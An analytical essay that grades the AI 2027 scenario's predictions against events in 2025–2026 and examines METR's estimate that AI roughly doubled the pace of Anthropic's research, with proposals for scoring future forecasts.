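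The blogger's broader concern is still reasonable. In the scenario, AI's contribution to research depends on both the level of uplift and its growth, so a lower starting level delays everything that follows. In the invented example, the world is seven and a half months behind the scenario and will stay that far behind if uplift keeps growing at the same rate in both. Uplift also has the weakest data of the measures, because nobody observes it directly and the authors estimated both the starting value and the later one.

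The example also reveals a quirk of the multiplier. With a constant delay of $L$ months, the pace after $t$ months is

$$m = 1 - \frac{L}{t}$$

If events stay 7.5 months behind the scenario, the measured pace of progress (the multiplier) is 17% of the scenario's after nine months and 64% after 21 months. Because the multiplier rises even when the delay stays the same, a rising multiplier is weak evidence that progress has accelerated.

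### The revision of August 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the type of average used. The project used about 75% for its own calculations.

If real progress averaged 65% of the scenario's pace over the first nine months and 75% over the first sixteen and a half, it had covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of December and 12.4 months by mid-August. That is 6.5 months of the scenario in 7.5 months, or 87% of its pace. On these figures, real progress was still falling further behind the scenario in 2026, but more slowly than before.

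However, the two grades don't cover the same predictions. In August the project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. It graded uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift with public models. Dropping the benchmark could have had a large effect. If it had been one of five equally weighted categories that averaged 0.65, removing its score of 0.19 would have raised the average to 0.77 even if nothing else had changed.

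A grader could publish one score for all the predictions so far and another for the recent period. Leaving out old predictions can make sense when judging the current pace, since a score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of it. But old misses still count when judging how accurate the authors were.

The largest numerical error in the August grading was on public salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no progress, but they suspect it was the wrong one, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

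AI Futures Project considers AI 2027's early-2026 chapter on automated coding very accurate, but thinks the mid-2026 chapter on China was more of a miss. As far as the group can tell, the Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects or made a huge push for compute. The story also gives OpenBrain stronger security than Anthropic and OpenAI have in reality.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind "basically right". One copy of the update puts the gap at about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the copy on the project's own blog puts it at about seven, and the verdict is the same in both. Without a margin of error stated in advance, a grader can accept a wide range of outcomes.

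### Did the grading change the authors' forecasts?

The authors use the grades as evidence about when AI will automate coding. Their milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The table shows how their median forecasts changed in 2026, based on Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update.

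| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | n/a | n/a | January 2029 |

The grades probably account for little of this. In April, Kokotajlo mentioned the 65% pace as one of several considerations, after METR's newer measurements and the spread of coding agents. In August he moved his median by one month because of the 75% figure, which by his calculation pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

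He found it striking that the project's three other methods gave similar dates. But the four results aren't independent evidence, because the pace multiplier is partly an average of the quantities the other methods use (time horizon, revenue and uplift). The authors also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose values for the three methods.

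Even people who share all this evidence can disagree widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Who decides what counts as a hit?

AI 2027 was graded by its own authors. Most of its text has no numbers, and in February they judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They published their reasons, so readers can check them, and several of the judgements are debatable.

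The AI 2027 team counted its prediction about personal assistants as correct. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and advertised it with an animation of a travel booking, but few people used it regularly. The team also counted its prediction about coding agents as correct, although it did not see the especially heavy use through Slack or Teams that the scenario describes. It marked itself down on the race between companies because the leading US developers were at most about two months apart, rather than the predicted 3–9 months.

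One long passage in AI 2027 describes how companies train a model and write a document of rules for its behaviour. AI Futures Project admits that this was already true in April 2025 and therefore easy to predict. Including such background is fair, but it shouldn't improve the scenario's grade.

A grader can avoid rewarding easy predictions by comparing the scenario's logarithmic score with a rival forecast's. If the writers had given a true statement 90% and a sceptic 30%, the scenario would lead by 1.10. If both had given it 99%, the scenario would gain nothing. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't attach probabilities to most of their statements, so nobody can do this calculation for AI 2027. Before publishing a future scenario, its writers could ask some sceptics to put a probability on each statement.

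A reader of the February post also pointed out that the authors had predicted models would be "frequently" updated without saying how often. He had expected daily or weekly retraining on new information, and said he would give the prediction a B or B minus. The authors replied that this kind of continual learning comes in the early-2027 chapter, so they hadn't predicted it for 2025.

Another reader asked how statements about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no such model seemed to exist. He said Agent-1 has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work on the project's graph. The best model METR had measured by the end of 2025 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The authors evidently graded how AI companies and their models behaved, without requiring a model as capable as Agent-1.

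A third reader objected to the grade of "on track" for AI capabilities in biological weapons, which was based on OpenAI and Anthropic moving their models to higher risk levels. He replied that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. He also saw little evidence that the models helped novices with laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues later supported this view.

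Outside graders haven't been consistently harsher than the scenario's own authors. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the world had essentially met every prediction for August 2025 by the end of September, about one month late. That is a pace of 83%, since it took six months to reach the scenario's fifth month. The review was too generous about SWE-bench Verified, where the authors had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* took the opposite view, though a commenter there warned that the computer-use benchmark OSWorld has serious grading problems.

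In a comment on the February post, one reader who had assessed the scenario the previous November said he would have put the pace at 75–80%. Another posted a chatbot's estimate of 70% for March 2026. Both figures came after the project published its own figure of 65%, which may have influenced them. A stronger check would use graders who hadn't seen the project's answers.

### The curve behind the date

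The model that helped produce the 2027 date has also been criticized. A computational physicist went through its code in 2025 and objected most strongly to one of its curves for the time horizon. The model assigned roughly 40% probability to steady exponential growth, and a similar share to a faster curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for $n$ doublings on the faster curve is

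$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45 \times (1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large $n$ becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite within that time, whatever its starting value. Even if AI could do only tasks lasting a billionth of a second today, the curve would still reach infinity on the same date. The critic also objected that the authors had treated the 10% as exact, although the result depends heavily on it.

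The table compares the two curves, both starting at 15 minutes in April 2025 and leaving out any speedup of research by AI.

| Date | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| End of 2026 | 6.3 hours | 16 hours |
| End of 2027 | 40 hours | About 1,500 hours |
| January 2029 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The table also shows why a good grade for 2025 is only weak evidence for the model. After nine months, the curves differ by less than 10%, well within METR's margin of error. They separate only later, in the part of the forecast that makes the scenario so dramatic.

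The authors accepted some of the criticisms but not the overall verdict, and Lifland revised the model. In December 2025 they replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had moved his own to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

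### Rival views of the same two years

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, could accept nearly everything that AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026. When it came out, some sceptical readers said that their own expectations for the technology differed from the scenario only from the start of 2027. The scenario's forecasts up to that point mainly extended trends that other people could see too.

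When such predictions come true, they are only weak evidence for the scenario if sceptics also thought them likely. Suppose believers in the scenario would have given its main predictions for 2025 and 2026 an 80% chance of coming roughly true, and sceptics 60%. If the predictions do come true, someone who was evenly divided between the two camps should, by Bayes' rule, move only to 57% in favour of the believers.

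Some of the predictions are more useful because sceptics would have rejected them. Two examples are that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and that research uplift would reach 1.9 by the end of the year. These predictions are also among the hardest to measure, and they matter most for the claim some people made in November that events had overtaken the scenario.

AI Futures Project expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to know confidently whether the rapid takeoff will begin in 2027. Lifland nevertheless thinks the rival views lead to different predictions even before very powerful AI exists. He expects evidence to build up before then, though he thinks people will have to interpret it carefully.

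### Improbable as a whole, useful in parts

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story makes 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$$

The expected number of correct claims is still 16. Grading each claim separately would show that the writer knew a good deal, even though the story would almost certainly fail as a single prediction.

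Claims in a real scenario depend on one another, so the chance that all of them come true is usually higher than this calculation suggests. Fast AI progress, for example, would make high revenue, a scramble for chips and worried governments all more likely. But a scenario can never be more likely than its least likely claim, and adding a detail cannot make it more likely. Readers can easily feel that it does, because details make the scenario more vivid.

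Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as one of many possible futures and call their task impossible, but argue that writing out the whole picture makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. For example, the nationalisation in the chapter on China didn't happen on schedule, but writing the chapter forced them to say when a government might react and how much compute it could bring together, which a list of separate benchmark forecasts would not have done.

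A scenario is also harder to grade because its events depend on each other. If the Chinese government never centralises its AI projects, the events that follow from that decision aren't independent failures. A grader can treat them as conditional forecasts and cancel them, but must then decide which events depended on the missing one. The writers could make this easier by marking those links in advance.

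### Other scenarios and their scorecards

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. He had planned to continue it all the way to human-level AI but published it only as far as 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that it got many things wrong, but credit it with predicting four developments more than a year before ChatGPT came out:

- models that reason in written steps
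- better results from giving a model more computing power when it answers
- sweeping controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs costing $100 million

These predictions were less obvious in 2021 than most of AI 2027's early predictions were in 2025, so they are better evidence of foresight. But the authors selected these hits themselves, and four hits out of six predictions would be stronger evidence than four out of sixty. Kokotajlo has also acknowledged that he was wrong about AI propaganda, which has been less effective than he feared. The 2021 scenario is a reason to take his next one seriously, but it doesn't provide a success rate.

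Other people have written several scorecards for *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted human-level AI by 2027, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars, and an arms race between the United States and China. For *How did Leo do* (2026), the reviewer had Anthropic's Claude check the main claims against evidence up to March 2026, followed by two rounds of criticism. One commenter thought Aschenbrenner had done very well apart from the race with China. Another corrected an error in the figure for Anthropic's revenue, which a human check should have caught.

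A two-year scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, lists three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. With only four verdicts, changing one makes a large difference to the result. One of the disputed claims was that the most advanced AI would remain secret and proprietary. This is still true if read narrowly, as a claim about the very best models. The reviewer graded a broader version, because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it, and gave it a worse grade. Both readings are defensible, and the essay's wording doesn't settle which one should be graded.

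A panel of judges could make such decisions instead of a single reviewer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with its expert panel, using scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked members to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Early reports presented these predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, an error that was later corrected.

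The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to describe it as rapid and 10% as slow. She would answer 20% for the rapid scenario, although she gives it no chance of happening. Another forecaster would give the same answer if he thought that rapid progress had a 20% chance and that everyone would recognise it. To learn the probability, the institute would have to ask a different question, such as how likely it is that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

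## Was the speed-up of AI research by AI foreseen?

The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research. Outsiders could hardly check this until 5 November 2026, when METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. If the estimate is right, the speed-up came sooner than most forecasters who gave numerical estimates had expected, including the scenario's authors.

### What forecasters expected

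In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people who had researched AI or forecast its progress, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress in *effective compute*, which is how much developers would have had to scale up an older model's training, using the algorithms of its day, to match a newer model. If the newer model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

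For the answer to be yes, effective compute must grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, which is a very demanding condition. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have increased a millionfold over those six years, and matching that in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups would have learned little from superhuman scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many of them already expected such scores by 2027. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, the experts' median was above 18%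 and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That gap did not close when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

These forecasts are still open, and they will be hard to score because a hypothetical panel of experts is supposed to judge when two very different models perform equally well.

According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times mentioned earlier. METR's *Notes* records that Thomas Kwa published a simple model in February that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The AI Futures Project made the forecast closest to being scorable. In August, even its most aggressive distribution, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

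Some signs of a speed-up appeared earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and for Mythos Preview the average estimate was four times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted figures of that size because METR's trial had shown how badly developers judge their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that a real fourfold gain would mean radically shorter timelines. Its author thought that well-informed staff would put the figure closer to 1.5.

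METR (2026) was also unconvinced in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risks from automated research were low. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small. It also criticised Anthropic, rightly it now seems, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

### How METR measured the pace

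METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

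$$a = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on the confidential evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

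The result depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Earlier this year Anthropic estimated that the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. Such a model could mark the start of faster growth or be a single jump followed by growth at the old pace. The table shows how many points the index would gain from October 2025 in each case, if the jump came by April.

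| By | Old pace | Old pace plus one jump | 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| October 2026 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |

The last two columns are almost the same in April, so telling them apart requires later models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi argues that the internal models rule out a single jump, though the public models alone would still allow for one.

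The index could also mislead in either direction. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives the same warning about an earlier acceleration in public data. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

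The choice of baseline matters for the 2025 survey too, because "twice as fast" and "three times as fast" could describe the same growth measured from different starting dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. If Anthropic's models had followed that trend and then sped up by another factor of 1.9, they would now be improving 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. This doesn't settle the survey question, because index points aren't effective compute.

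### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

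The acceleration of 2024 was about as large as the one METR found, and Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, not to AI doing research. A doubling of the pace is therefore weak evidence of automation unless we can rule out another change of method.

The staff's estimates don't supply the missing evidence. The figure of 12 from the informal polls was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If people really worked 12 times as fast and the company progressed only twice as fast, waiting, checking and limits on computing power must have offset nearly all of the gain. It is at least as likely that the estimates were too high.

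To get from METR's two figures to the effect of AI alone, an analyst has to decide what "80% of the acceleration" means. The figure of 1.8 given earlier is 1 plus 80% of the extra speed. Since speed-ups multiply, it is arguably better to divide them on a logarithmic scale:

$$m = a^{s}$$

Here $a$ is the total acceleration, $s$ is AI's share and $m$ is the acceleration due to AI. If $a$ is 2 and $s$ is 0.8, then $m$ is 1.74. The next table applies the formula to METR's range and to three possible shares.

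| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was below METR's central estimate, but it covers almost the whole range in the first row, which METR doesn't rule out. He may also have meant an average for the year. If the speed-up from AI grew from 1.1 times in January to 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, the average for 2026 would be about 1.4, slightly above his range.

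The table also helps to explain a dispute about Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, it put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Both statements are consistent with a total acceleration of 2, because that total would meet the threshold only if all of it came from AI.

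METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic may have been wrong in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the new evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. People with access to much of the same data disagree about whether a threshold written in advance has been met, which is a bad sign for any forecast question that relies on it.

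### Five months ahead of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update takes METR's figures to mean that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which matches the logarithmic calculation above. It says this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the scenario would reach the same speed-up in about April 2027. If events were moving at 75% of the scenario's pace overall, as the project estimated in August, the world would instead be about five months behind the scenario.

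An overall pace of 1.7 is ahead of schedule even though the scenario has AI making research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The 1.9 applies to research on algorithms, whereas progress also comes from more compute. If each contributes half, research that is 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. For an overall pace of 1.7, research would have to be 2.4 times as fast.

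Anthropic's position still doesn't look like April 2027 in the scenario, when a superhuman coder has existed for a month. Anthropic's AI still mostly assists people. Perhaps AI assistants help research more than the scenario's authors assumed, or perhaps the 1.7 figure is too high. A forecaster who relied on the speed-up alone would be ignoring this mismatch.

The project changed its forecasts a great deal, and METR's report was the largest single influence. Its main milestone is now the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the authors expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate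 all white-collar work before 2028.

They checked the new date with several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
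| Keep only simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method runs the project's existing model many times and discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, that outcome had less than a 4% chance, so more than 96% of the simulations are discarded. In the remaining simulations, AI improves unusually fast and continues to do so after November. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later, because the simulations that remained then had slower growth than before.

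Filtering in this way treats METR's estimate as a fact about November. A surprising measurement can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose someone started with a 4% chance of a true speed-up of 1.7 or more. They think that a report like METR's would appear 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, they should put the probability at

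$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.05} \approx 33\%$$

This is a large change from 4%, but the smaller speed-up is still twice as likely as the larger one. People who already trusted Anthropic's other signs of acceleration would start above 4% and end with a higher probability too. The table's other methods don't provide much independent support, because most of them extend data from Anthropic or use the same speed-up.

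Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why their earlier model was wrong but did not reach a firm answer. Until they do, a corrected model could give an earlier or later date than their new forecast.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

A forecast that extends today's pace of AI progress is much less dramatic than one in which each improvement speeds up the next. In July 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models this feedback and examines when it would be strong enough to sustain the acceleration on its own. The answer depends on the balance between better AI doing research faster and the remaining discoveries becoming harder to make.

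A simplified example shows why the balance matters. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. If every improvement doubles the speed of research, the second takes nine months, the third just under seven, and so on, and the whole series fits within four years. If every improvement makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. Progress then slows down even though AI speeds up research at every step.

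We can't tell from a single estimate of 1.7 which case applies, since both begin with AI making research faster. Forecasters need to know how the speed-up changes as models improve, and how much harder the next discoveries are. METR had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute to prevent a marked acceleration, so it was surprised to find no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. Its understanding changed several times during the assessment, however, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

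### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received the verdict without the evidence. METR itself says that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

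Anthropic also had a financial interest in looking formidable, because it was about to sell shares to the public, which began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* harshly criticises the safety measures that Dario Amodei announced 11 days later. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The blog points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

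This objection to relying on Anthropic's word is fair, but it is weaker against METR's estimate. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Its estimate was also higher than Anthropic's published ones. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to advertise its speed, it would have had little reason to understate the acceleration in August. The greater risk is an honest error that outsiders can't find, because they can't refit the line or check the 80% figure.

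### A question for 2027

To score next year's forecasts, organisers should ask separately about the pace of progress and AI's share in it. Public models are enough for the first question:

> How fast will Anthropic's best public model improve from 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027, as a multiple of its rate from 1 March 2024 to 30 September 2025? The answer is the slope of a straight line fitted to Anthropic's record-setting models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the later period, divided by the slope for the earlier period. Both slopes will come from the first edition of the index published on or after 31 January 2028. Each model counts from its public release date. If fewer than three models set a record in the later period, the organisers will cancel the question.

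Using one edition for both slopes prevents a revision from changing only one of them, and lets Epoch add harder benchmarks if the current ones become too easy. Dating every model by its release also matters. If training usually ended three months before release, and an analyst dated old models by release but new ones by the end of training, the newest models would seem to arrive three months early and the recent slope would look too steep.

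The two sides should give clearly different answers. Someone who thinks Mythos was a single jump should forecast a ratio near 1, while someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of 2027 should forecast well above 2. Forecast errors should be measured on a logarithmic scale because the answer is a ratio. The drawback is that Anthropic can hold models back, which would lower the ratio even if its research were accelerating.

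AI's share of the acceleration is harder to measure. METR could state now how it will divide the acceleration among causes, then repeat its assessment in October 2027 and publish a central estimate. The organisers could keep the confidential evidence sealed for a later check. A randomised trial inside a company would be better, with some research teams using the newest models and others using models from a year earlier. Anthropic's 14-day rule will create a small version of this comparison, but two weeks is too short for most research to show results.

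The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, could provide open evidence sooner. METR has classified which contributions came from humans and which from AI agents. Organisers could ask forecasters what share of the time saved in 2027 will come from agents' ideas, and anyone could check the answer. However, cheap experiments on a small model are much easier to automate than research on the largest models.

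The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they also need a rule for what counts as one. Anthropic has already announced a delay of at least six weeks. If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues could say that the condition failed. They could avoid a dispute over this by stating now how many months of delay, at how many companies, would cancel the forecasts.
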